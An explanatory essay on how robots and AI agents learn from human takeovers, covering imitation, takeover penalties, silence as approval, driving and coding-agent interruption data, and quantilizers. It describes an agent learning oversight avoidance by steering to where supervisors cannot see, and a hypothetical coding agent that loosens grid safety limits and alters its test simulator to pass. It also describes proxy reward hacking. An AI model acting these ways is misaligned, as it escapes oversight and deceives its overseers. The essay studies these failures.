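# Is the caution that AI agents inherit from human supervisors a safety feature or an alignment tax?

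## What does an agent learn from when a human takes over?

Many robots, driving systems and software agents learn part of their behaviour from takeovers, in which a human supervisor watching the agent stops, overrides or replaces what it is doing. Research papers also call these interventions, interruptions or disengagements. Training on takeovers requires fairly little human effort, because the supervisor need not demonstrate the whole task and some methods need no numerical statement of the goal. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained mobile robots this way in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, with parcel delivery among the intended uses.

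Some supervisors let a robot get close to trouble before they take over, while others stop it at the first odd movement. An agent that learns from the more cautious supervisors may come to hold back in the same places. This inherited caution comes from when and how the supervisors took over, not from the agent's own estimate of the risk. It might protect people from mistakes that nobody foresaw, or it might just make agents slow. Which happens depends a good deal on what information the training method takes from a takeover.

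### A delivery robot at the kerb

One example is a small robot that carries parcels along pavements and crosses roads while a supervisor watches through its cameras. At each moment the robot is in some state, which includes its position and speed, the distance to the nearest car and the colour of the traffic light. It chooses an action, such as go, wait or brake. The rule it uses to choose is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The next state depends on the action and on what the traffic does.

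A reward is a number that scores each step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the total reward over time as high as the method can. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) explains that the designers specify which outcomes count as good, and the agent learns the behaviour itself through training. Later rewards usually count for slightly less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty ten steps from now keeps about 90% of its weight, so it still affects what the robot does at this step.

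Suppose a needless stop wastes 1 minute and a collision is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. If going ahead carries a probability *p* of a collision, and stopping reliably prevents it, then going ahead loses the equivalent of 1,000*p* minutes on average and stopping loses about 1. The robot should stop whenever *p* is above roughly 1 in 1,000.

A supervisor who steps in exactly at the break-even point will, 999 times out of 1,000, stop a robot that would have crossed without harm. The supervisor has made no mistake in these cases, so a large number of false alarms does not show that a supervisor is too cautious. Judging that requires comparing the supervisor's takeover threshold, meaning how bad or risky the robot's action must look before the supervisor steps in, with the threshold that the costs justify.

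In practice nobody can give the robot the true *p*, and the designers may also struggle to write the reward. Collisions are easy to list, but a robot can also frighten a pedestrian or block a wheelchair on a dropped kerb. Takeovers are useful because people will press the stop button in such cases even if they have never written them down.

Now suppose the robot rolls off the kerb just as a van comes round the corner. The supervisor slams on the brakes, the robot stops a metre into the road, and the van goes past. The robot could learn at least three different lessons from being trained on this.

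### Copying the correction

The oldest approach treats the supervisor's action as correct and trains the robot to imitate it. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to recordings of an expert who does the task well. The recordings contain only the states that the expert gets into, so a small error puts the robot in an unfamiliar state, where it is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's own states can make as many as *T*²ε errors over *T* steps. A robot that errs once in 1,000 decisions could therefore make up to 10 errors in a task of 100 decisions, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

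Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner runs its current policy, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The next policy trains on these labels and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. This teaches the learner what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In theory, errors then grow in proportion to *T* rather than its square, as long as the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes.

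The original DAgger does not depend on takeovers, so the expert may have to supply labels without being fully in control, and people steer badly when the vehicle does not respond to them. *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide who drives. The supervisor takes control when the robot leaves the states the supervisor judges safe, steers it back, and returns control. Only the supervisor's actions during these recoveries enter the training data.

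From the new entry, the delivery robot can learn to brake hard when a van is this close and its wheels are already in the road. That is useful, but the data leave out the decision that caused the trouble, which was to leave the kerb. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy can copy such recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. Even so, *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes many existing systems as using the human segments as demonstrations and either discarding the robot's own segments or leaving them unlabelled.

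Caution can pass to the robot directly. If the supervisor brakes when the van is still 80 metres off, the robot learns to brake for vans at 80 metres. Caution can also pass less obviously, because the human has information that the robot lacks, as Kelly and colleagues note. If the supervisor brakes because of a child behind a parked car, but the robot's sensors register only the car, copying teaches the robot to brake for parked cars. This could be a nuisance on every street in the city, or a sensible habit, since children do run out from behind parked cars.

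### Counting the takeover as a penalty

A supervisor can often recognise a mistake without being able to correct it well. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. They note that it is probably better to teach the car to avoid such situations than to slam on the brakes. Their method trains the agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step.

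After the incident with the van, a robot trained this way would change what it does before the point of takeover, because the penalty also counts, slightly discounted, against the steps that led up to it. It might wait at the kerb until the van has passed or use a different crossing. The method needs only that the supervisor be more likely to step in when the robot's action is a bad one, even if the supervisor then brakes poorly.

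The drawback is that the robot receives the same penalty, −1, whether a takeover prevented a 1,000-minute collision or interrupted a safe crossing. The ratio of 1,000 to 1 can affect the robot only through the supervisor's threshold for taking over, and if that threshold is too low, nothing else in the reward corrects it. Worse, a robot that never leaves the kerb can score 0, the highest possible total. Only a supervisor who also takes over when the robot waits too long could prevent this, and a supervisor who thinks of the stop button purely as a safety device will not do that.

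### Taking the absence of a takeover as approval

Most of the time the supervisor does nothing, and the agent may learn from this too. Spencer and colleagues assume that as long as the human leaves the robot alone, its actions are good enough, even where the human would have acted differently. They label the robot's actions as good enough up to some point before the takeover, and its last actions before the takeover as bad. The supervisor's own actions form a separate group for the robot to copy. Training fits a score that must stay below a fixed threshold for the good-enough actions and above it for the bad ones, and the robot picks the action with the lowest score.

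In the van example, this approach marks the ride along the pavement as acceptable and the roll off the kerb as bad, and it keeps the hard braking as an example of how to recover. The robot would keep doing what it did on crossings where nobody took over. Spencer and colleagues show that, in theory, the supervisor doesn't even need to drive, because a stop signal alone can be enough to learn a policy that mostly stays within the good-enough region.

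Designers choose how far back the bad stretch reaches, and their choice also affects how cautious the robot becomes. If they mark the last two seconds, the robot learns that rolling in front of a van is bad, but if they mark the last twenty, it also learns that the ordinary approach to the kerb may be bad too. Approval is unreliable when the supervisor isn't paying attention. If the supervisor is looking at another screen when the robot slips across in front of a bus, the near miss goes into the data as good enough.

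Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to work out how much approval there is in a given silence. They ask whether a person would stop a household robot that is moving fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and then whether the same person would bother if the jar were plastic. The stakes matter, and so does the effort of stepping in. In their model the supervisor compares the value of their own preferred action with the value of what they expect the robot to do, subtracts a constant *c* for the effort, and steps in with probability

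Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − *c*),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability.

In the kerb example, suppose the supervisor expects the robot to go and puts the risk of a collision at 1 in 500. Measured in minutes, going loses 2 on average and stopping loses 1, so stopping is better by 1 minute. If stepping in takes no effort, the model's takeover probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If the supervisor has to log in to a console first, and the bother is equivalent to losing 3 minutes, the probability falls to Φ(−2), about 2%. A supervisor's silence is therefore fairly strong evidence of approval when stepping in is effortless, but close to worthless as evidence when they have to log in first.

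In the model, the supervisor acts on a prediction of what the robot will do, before seeing it do anything. Someone who watched the robot misjudge a van last week may therefore stop it earlier today, whatever it was about to do. An agent that learns from such takeovers inherits some caution that its current policy no longer warrants.

Real systems often combine these lessons, and a single takeover can contain more than one. For example, the supervisor who stops the robot in front of the van may then steer it to the far pavement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats protective withdrawals and task-recovery demonstrations as different learning signals and recommends recording them separately. A robot that learns only from withdrawals has many examples of stopping but few of finishing the job.

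### The dispute over inherited caution

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines an alignment tax as the extra time, computing power or money, or the lost performance, involved in making sure that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people want), compared with building one that is not. For the delivery robot, the tax is mainly extra minutes.

Suppose the robot estimates the risk of a collision at a certain kind of crossing to be 1 in 10,000, but has learned from a nervous supervisor to wait there anyway. If the estimate is right, waiting at 10,000 such crossings loses 10,000 minutes and prevents one collision, worth 1,000 minutes, so nine-tenths of the waiting is wasted. People who see inherited caution as lost usefulness have this sort of calculation in mind, and the arithmetic is correct.

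But the estimate may be wrong. The sensors may miss cyclists at dusk, or the designers may have left some kind of harm out of the reward. If the true risk is 20 in 10,000, the same 10,000 minutes of waiting prevent 20 collisions and save 20,000 minutes. In this example, waiting saves time overall if the true risk is more than ten times the estimate. On this view, inherited caution protects against errors that nobody has found yet. Formal work on quantilizers takes a similar approach. These agents pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of behaviours instead of taking the single best action.

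So the two camps disagree mostly about facts, namely how often an agent's goals or estimates are that badly off, and whether the supervisor's caution falls in the places where they are off. A supervisor's nervousness about vans doesn't protect against an agent's failure to notice cyclists, but it still slows the agent down.

The margin view would gain support if agents trained by supervisors who stop them early did less harm than other agents when the agent's goal or risk estimate was wrong in a way the supervisors had not anticipated. The comparison should include agents that are equally slow but hold back at random, because any robot that rarely crosses the road will rarely be hit. The tax view would gain support if a bolder agent finished more deliveries with no more harm, under conditions varied enough to expose hidden errors.

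A further worry for both positions is that all three lessons depend on what the supervisor did, so they reflect harm only to the extent that the supervisor notices it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) models the takeover as an emergency stop that the expert triggers when "something bad happens". As long as that holds, an agent that avoids takeovers also avoids harm. But suppose the cameras work well at one junction, and the supervisor takes over in 1 crossing out of 100. At a second junction, a hedge blocks the view and collisions are five times as likely, yet the supervisor takes over in only 1 crossing out of 1,000. The penalty method penalises the robot a tenth as often at the second junction, so the robot may learn to favour it without anything like an intention to deceive. This is oversight avoidance, which means steering towards situations where takeovers are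 unlikely, whether or not they are safer. The supervisor could easily mistake it for caution, because takeovers become less frequent.

Takeover counts cannot settle this because, as *Physical AI* observes, fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures increase. Researchers would have to measure harm separately, including in places the supervisor cannot see, such as at the hedge. If collisions fall there as well as in front of the cameras, the robot has probably learned something about traffic. If takeovers fall while collisions at the hedge hold steady or rise, it has learned where the supervisor is not looking.

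## How cautious are human supervisors, and does the agent become cautious too?

Whether a supervisor is too cautious depends on two costs and a probability. Call the cost of stopping the robot *c*, the cost of the harm *H*, and the chance that the robot does harm if nobody stops it *p*. Letting the robot carry on loses *pH* on average. Stopping it loses *c*, if the stop reliably prevents the harm. The supervisor should therefore step in when *pH* is greater than *c*, or

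*p* > *c*/*H*.

For the robot at the kerb, the supervisor's threshold is a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 999 of every 1,000 takeovers at that level of risk are false alarms. But many takeovers happen well above the threshold, so a supervisor's record also depends on the street. On a busy road where the typical takeover comes at a risk of 1 in 50, 98% of takeovers are false alarms. On a quiet road, the same supervisor with the same threshold might reach 99.9%, and a manager comparing the two records could easily conclude that the supervisor had become more nervous. Only the least risky cases in which the supervisor still stops the robot reveal the threshold.

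Late stops do not always work. If braking prevents only half of the collisions, a stop saves *pH*/2, and the threshold rises to 1 in 500. The supervisor can often do better by braking earlier, when a stop is more likely to work. Early braking causes more false alarms because it is less clear at that point that the van will come near the robot, but the additional collisions it prevents can justify them.

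Supervisors may also weigh collisions and delays differently from their employer. A safety driver who expects to lose the job after a collision might count the collision as 10,000 lost minutes instead of 1,000. That driver would step in at a risk of 1 in 10,000, where each stop wastes 1 minute to save a tenth of a minute on average. A supervisor with six robots to watch and a delivery quota might count every wasted minute as two, and would let the risk reach 1 in 500 before stepping in. Which kind of supervisor is more typical is an empirical question, and the answer affects what the robot learns.

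### What a penalty of −1 leaves out

Even a supervisor with exactly the right threshold teaches the robot little of this calculation if every takeover carries the same penalty. Suppose the robot must choose between two routes and has not yet learned to avoid takeovers on either. The first route has two crossings, each with a collision risk of 1 in 900. The second has one crossing, with a risk of 1 in 10. The supervisor rightly stops the robot at all three crossings, so the first route scores −2 and the second −1, and the robot comes to prefer the second. If the supervisor later leaves, the second route loses an average of 100 minutes per trip, compared with about 2 for the first.

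The frequency of takeovers can restore some of the lost information, because real supervisors do not react every time. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model from *MILE*, if intervening takes no effort, the supervisor stops the robot about 54% of the time at the 1-in-900 crossings and almost always at the 1-in-10 crossing. The average penalty is then 0.54 at each safer crossing and 1 at the dangerous one, a ratio of less than two, while the expected harm differs by a factor of 90. The robot would still prefer the dangerous route, but only narrowly.

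Designers can add other rewards as a counterweight. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave robot arms +10 for finishing a task, −1 for the step before a takeover and, on real robots, −0.05 for most other steps. Ignoring discounting, avoiding one takeover is worth a delay of about 20 steps. Under these rewards, the robot can't score well by doing nothing. But the designers choose this trade-off, and it is the same whether the takeover prevented a scratch or a broken wrist.

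### Ready supervisors and biased supervisors

RLIF, the penalty method from the first section, works in rounds. The designers first fill a memory with a few example runs in which every reward is zero. In each round, the robot acts while the supervisor watches. The supervisor may take over for a few steps and hand back control, so one run can contain several takeovers, each with a penalty of −1. All the steps, including the supervisor's, go into the memory. A reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from someone else's actions as well as the robot's then updates the policy.

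To analyse the method, Luo and colleagues separate how well the supervisor drives from how well the supervisor judges driving. In their model, the supervisor estimates how well things will go after the robot's action and after the action they would have taken themselves. If the robot's action looks worse by more than a margin δ, the supervisor steps in with high probability, such as 95%. Otherwise, the supervisor still steps in 5% of the time, by mistake. With a small δ, the supervisor steps in even over slight flaws.

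Luo and colleagues prove that a policy which avoids takeovers as well as possible falls short of the best possible policy by at most

min(V⋆ − Vref, V⋆ − Vexp) + δε/(1 − γ).

Here V⋆ is the best policy's total discounted reward under the true reward function, which the robot never sees. Vexp is the same total for the supervisor's own driving, and Vref is the same total for the driving that the supervisor's judgement favours. The discount factor is γ, and ε is the share of steps on which the trained robot departs from the supervisor's driving or from the favoured driving, whichever share is larger.

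Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no policy can total more than 100. Let V⋆ be 90, Vref 88, Vexp 86 and ε 0.1. With a tolerant supervisor whose δ is 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 5, and the robot loses at most 2 + 5 = 7. If the supervisor steps in much more readily and δ drops to 0.1, the second term falls to 1 and the robot loses at most 3. If δ stays at 0.1 but the supervisor has poor judgement, with Vref at 60 and Vexp at 58, the maximum loss rises to 30 + 1 = 31.

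So in this theory, a supervisor who intervenes readily does no harm if their judgement is sound, and their readiness even tightens the guarantee. A biased supervisor does cause harm. For example, someone who believes that every van within 80 metres is about to hit the robot will favour driving with a lot of pointless waiting, which lowers Vref. Two supervisors may both look "cautious" because they take over often, even though one is fussy about small errors and the other misjudges the danger from vans.

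The theorem assumes that the supervisor's own driving would pass the supervisor's own test, so Vexp can be at most δ/(1 − γ) below Vref. That is 10 points when δ is 0.1 and only 1 point when δ is 0.01. The theorem therefore mostly excludes the case RLIF seems made for, supervisors who intervene very readily and judge well but drive badly. It also assumes that training succeeds. In practice, a beginner robot that does everything slightly wrong would receive −1 at almost every turn from a fussy supervisor, and would learn little from the penalties about which of its actions were worse.

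The simulations do include supervisors who judge well but control the robot badly. Luo and colleagues trained artificial supervisors of varying skill for three tasks: a robot hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The table gives results for the weakest and strongest supervisors on each task. Pen scores are success rates in per cent, and walker and hopper scores are on a scale where a reference expert gets about 100. The table also includes HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections, for comparison.

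| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on good judgement | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |

A supervisor who could hop at only 15% of the reference level trained a robot that reached 108%, because the supervisor knew when the robot was doing badly. When takeovers came at random, the average fell to 75%, and results varied widely between runs. On the walker and hopper tasks, random takeovers hurt less when the supervisor controlled the robot well, probably because the supervisor's good actions were also stored in the memory without penalties. On the pen task, random takeovers did serious harm even with the strongest supervisor,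 whose robot fell from 88% to 43%.

In another test on the walker, Luo and colleagues made the supervisors' judgement worse but left their driving unchanged. With judgement learned from a 10% expert's data, the weakest driver's robot scored 34 instead of 103, and the strongest driver's scored 79 instead of 109. A poor driver with good judgement was therefore a better teacher on average than an excellent driver with poor judgement, though the runs behind the 79 average varied enormously. These artificial supervisors judged badly because they had learned from bad data, not because they were overcautious, so the experiment supports the general point about judgement but doesn't show what a bias towards caution would do.

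A person can also provide usable takeovers. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials.

### Robot supervisors often step in because nothing is happening

The argument that agents inherit caution assumes that supervisors are cautious. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes people take over from a robot. Eight people who already knew how to steer a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its estimates to score every state and action.

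Just before a takeover, the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, but its action looked about the same as at other times. This pattern held for all eight people and all three tasks. If people reacted to individual bad actions, as in the RLIF model, the action should have looked worse just before a takeover.

The corrections were also far from perfect. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the time needed to reach the goal after a person's action by the time needed after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 during takeovers, compared with 1.91 when people demonstrated a task from the start. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal than before. Some of the gap may arise because people who take over start from a worse situation.

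The pattern of takeovers looks much more like impatience than caution, but that was likely in a simulation where nothing could break or get hurt. Participants also received an introduction to the procedure, and they stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. A rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on bad actions, but only 17.5% of its takeover predictions were correct, so most of the timing remains unexplained.

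Some of the variation in when supervisors step in may be noise. Zhang and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks for the same video differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A delivery robot moving at walking pace covers over 4 metres in that time, which could take it from the pavement into the road. It makes little sense to treat such an operator's threshold as a single number.

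The training method can then add further caution. In *GAINS*, the robot compares several possible actions by their worse predicted outcomes and picks the one whose worse outcomes are least bad. If an operator would stop the same movement on some viewings but not on others, the robot gives extra weight to the stops, so it may end up more careful than the operator usually is.

Teegavarapu and colleagues drew a different lesson for training. Their algorithm, also called Q-OIL, needs a reward for completing the task and adds a bonus for each step under human control. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person did without treating it as correct. But the robot might learn to get into trouble to earn the bonus, so the algorithm keeps two estimates of how good each action is. The first uses only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first estimate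 for everything afterwards, so the bonus never raises the estimated value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. The robot follows the second estimate and also imitates the person slightly. The bonus fades as takeovers become rare.

When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL performed best, and RLIF failed to learn within the allowed 8,000 and 12,000 steps. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning succeeded in none. Under Q-OIL, a takeover no longer marks a place to avoid, so a nervous supervisor would pass on caution mainly through slow or timid corrections, which the task reward can eventually outweigh.

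### Drivers want more speed, and sometimes more distance

Driving involves real danger and provides far more takeovers to study. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers supervising cars that controlled speed and steering. About 60% coincided with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. In these cases, the drivers mostly wanted to go somewhere the system would not take them. An agent that received a reward of −1 for each of these takeovers would learn to avoid junctions.

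There is evidence that concern about safety prompted some of the remaining takeovers. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how people brake after taking over, and used it to predict how fast a car should be closing on the vehicle in front. The more the assisted car's closing speed exceeded the prediction, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. The effect was clear, but including it only slightly improved predictions based on speed and distance.

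Most of these situations were not close calls. The usual measure is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. The median takeover had a lowest time to collision of 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after the system switched off. In a separate screening of 3,662 takeovers with a usable reading, 142 (about 4%) went below 2 seconds. These figures don't prove that drivers are overcautious, because the threshold calculation shows that a sensible driver steps in while there is still plenty of time. Taking over also needs time to work. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual driving. Wang and Zhou point out that their data cannot show what would have happened without the takeover, so nobody can count the false alarms.

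Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked drivers why they intervened. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week with a system that controlled only speed, and recorded a voice note after each intervention. They intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 54% of interventions were due to personal preference, 28% to traffic situations the system was not built for, and 12% to wrong information from sensors or maps.

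On straight roads, about 85% of the preference interventions were for more speed and 15% for less. The faster drivers asked to go above the legal limit, so a car that learned from them would inherit their impatience and learn to speed. But at turns, the same group asked for less speed about as often as for more.

This is partly because a takeover reflects a disagreement between a person and a particular system. Porsche's system kept to the speed limit, so on a straight road most of the disagreement came from people who wanted to go faster. If it had driven 20 km/h over the limit, the same people might have braked constantly and seemed cautious. Commuters hurrying to work are also a poor proxy for professional safety drivers, whose job is to prevent accidents.

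### Interrupting a coding agent

People interrupt software agents for a different mix of reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. People also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%).

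None of these groups is mainly about preventing damage, although some of the corrections must have prevented it. The list covers 68% of the interruptions, and Claude did the sorting, so it could be missing a smaller group of worried users. Still, an agent trained to avoid these interruptions would mostly learn to find out the context first and to work faster.

As users gained experience, they interrupted Claude more often but required manual approval less often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of Claude's turns, and experienced users about 9%. Over a similar progression, the share of sessions in which users let Claude act without any manual approval rose from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so have little to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. The two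 measures suggest opposite conclusions about whether users grew more cautious, so neither is enough alone. The trends may also have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the product asks for approval by default until users change the setting.

The threshold formula suggests that approving fewer actions by hand can be reasonable. If checking an edit takes 10 seconds and undoing a bad one takes 5 minutes, checking saves time only when more than 1 edit in 30 is bad. For a command that might wipe a customer database, a loss equivalent to 10,000 minutes, the same check is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 60,000. Full auto-approval skips the check in both cases. By August 2026 Claude Code also had an "auto mode" as an alternative to constant approvals. Simon Willison, who writes about software, welcomed it because people who must click OK every few steps get tired of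 checking. This fatigue is another reason for caution with such data, because approvals clicked by tired people look the same in a training set as considered ones.

### Nobody seems to have measured the caution of professional supervisors

None of these studies compares the risk at which a supervisor steps in with the risk at which stepping in becomes worthwhile. Research on professional test drivers of self-driving cars doesn't make this comparison either. The studies that *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews sort disengagements by cause and by whether the driver or the system started them. In one California sample, drivers started 25% of disengagements, but that share doesn't measure how cautious they were.

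No one appears to have published a measurement of risk aversion in safety drivers or robot supervisors. Researchers should be able to make one by adapting the video test from *GAINS* to simulated scenes. They could run each scene many times without a takeover to find the true risk, and charge participants a known price for every stop. A supervisor who kept stopping scenes with a risk well below *c*/*H* would be too cautious by that standard. Until someone does this, the claim that safety drivers are risk-averse is a plausible guess based on their incentives.

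### When the agent learns caution and when it learns haste

When an agent is penalized for takeovers, its caution depends on how much more often the supervisor takes over when it goes ahead than when it waits. Suppose a robot reaches a crossing where going carries a 1 in 200 risk of collision and loses 5 minutes on average, while waiting loses 1 minute, so it should wait. One supervisor takes over 20% of the time when the robot goes and 10% when it waits. Another takes over 10% of the time when it goes and 20% when it waits. If the robot tries each action equally often, both supervisors take over 15% of the time and look equally strict in the logs. But the robot learns to wait under the first supervisor and to go under the second.

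At a safer crossing, with a risk of 1 in 10,000, going loses only a tenth of a minute. If the supervisors behave as before, the first robot now wastes time and the second is right to go. In both places the robot also exaggerates its supervisor's preference. The first supervisor was only twice as likely to object to going as to waiting, but a robot that minimises takeovers will wait every time.

A robot that learns by copying its supervisor's corrections becomes cautious if the supervisor brakes early, and hasty if the supervisor takes over to get it moving when it stalls. A reward for finishing the task discourages excessive waiting, but it can also strengthen haste that the robot learned from an impatient supervisor.

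Inherited caution is therefore most likely in a robot that can do visible harm, with a supervisor who answers for accidents and has no reason to object to delays. Inherited impatience is more likely when mistakes do little harm and the supervisor is waiting for the result, as with much coding work. The timing of data collection may also matter. In Porsche's preliminary tests, drivers new to the system used it more cautiously and took time to start correcting it to suit themselves. An agent trained on data from the first weeks of a deployment might inherit caution that the same supervisors would no longer show a few months later.

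## Does staying close to accepted behaviour limit the damage from a wrong goal?

A robot that minimises takeovers will do whatever its supervisors object to least, even if hardly anyone has ever seen it done. Designers can guard against this by keeping the robot close to behaviour that people have already watched and accepted. This is a kind of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without maximising its score, because the goal may be misstated. Some versions of this approach have a mathematical guarantee that holds even if nobody knows what is wrong with the goal.

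### Why pushing harder can make things worse

Suppose the delivery robot knows 1,000 routes and uses them all equally often. Its score is the number of minutes a route saves compared with the slowest one. On 999 routes the savings range evenly from 0 to 10 minutes, and the robot does no harm. The remaining route cuts through a hospital's ambulance bay. It saves 12 minutes, but the robot gets in the way of ambulances, which is as bad as losing 500 minutes. The score leaves out this harm because the designers never thought of ambulances.

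The score is correct for 99.9% of the routes, but a robot that maximises it will drive through the ambulance bay on every trip. The table shows what happens if the robot picks at random from its best-scoring routes instead. All figures are averages per trip, in minutes.

| Routes the robot picks from | Time saved | Hidden harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Best 250 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
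| Best 100 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Best 10 | 10.2 | 50.0 | −39.8 |
| Best 1 | 12.0 | 500.0 | −488.0 |

Using the score a little is better than ignoring it. But narrowing the choice from the best 100 routes to the best 10 saves only about 40 more seconds per trip and makes the harm ten times as large.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example of the same pattern. The true reward starts at 0.3085. As the agent optimizes a flawed proxy (a score that stands in for the true goal) more strongly, the true reward rises to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398. With another proxy, the true reward falls from the start, because that proxy badly overrates an output the agent already produces fairly often. One tightly limited method reached a proxy score of 0.870 but a true reward of only 0.042. So even mild optimization can fail if the proxy's error lies close to normal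 behaviour.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways the true reward can change as optimization gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall immediately. The point where a rise turns into a fall is the "hacking threshold". Designers would like to stop optimizing there, but they usually can't measure the true reward, which is why they use a proxy.

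El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from pushing hard on a proxy depends critically on the tail of the distribution of errors, meaning how likely very large gaps between the proxy and the true goal are. If driving through the ambulance bay did only 1 minute of harm, the robot that always used it would come out 11 minutes ahead per trip. Picking from the best 250 routes would then waste more than 2 minutes a trip and prevent almost no harm, so the caution would be almost entirely an alignment tax.

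Searching many options also tends to turn up the errors. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots generated several candidate actions and carried out the one with the highest predicted score. The more candidates they compared, the more they favoured those whose predicted scores were too high.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take this argument to its extreme. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that acts at random is unlikely to do much damage, because getting a change accepted takes skill. An extremely capable agent has to minimise outages while passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes.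 Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

The designers could forbid both tricks once they had seen them, but Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, designers must supply an enormous amount of information to specify a goal that stays safe however capable the agent becomes. Any one safe outcome they describe will probably be out of reach, so they also have to supply a long list of alternatives. The basic theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Human preferences surely have more pattern than either version assumes, so the theorem may overstate the difficulty.

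### Taylor's quantilizer

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that optimizes mildly by design. Her quantilizer needs three things:

- a base distribution γ, which gives each action *a* a probability γ(*a*) and describes behaviour that people trust, such as what a human would be likely to do;
- a score *U*(*a*) for each action;
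- a fraction *q*, greater than 0 and at most 1.

The agent ranks the actions from highest score to lowest and goes down the list until their probabilities under γ add up to *q*. It then picks one of these actions at random, each with probability γ(*a*)/*q*. If the last action included would take the total past *q*, the agent counts only as much of that action's probability as fits.

With *q* = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards 0, the agent approaches always picking the best-scoring action that the base distribution ever takes. In the table of routes, *q* = 0.25 corresponds to the best 250 routes and *q* = 0.01 to the best 10.

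Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which can be zero but not negative. Nobody needs to know what *c* is. Writing *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer picks *a*, the construction ensures that *Q*(*a*) is never more than γ(*a*)/*q*. Therefore

expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm under γ.

If the trusted behaviour causes a collision in 1 out of 10,000 runs, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes a collision in at most 1 out of 100.

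The rate of harm reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions rank in the top 1%, as the ambulance bay did. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. But designers who want a guarantee have to plan for the limit of 1 in 100, which is high. If a collision is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, that rate means an average loss of 10 minutes per run. With *q* = 0.1, the average loss at the limit is 1 minute per run.

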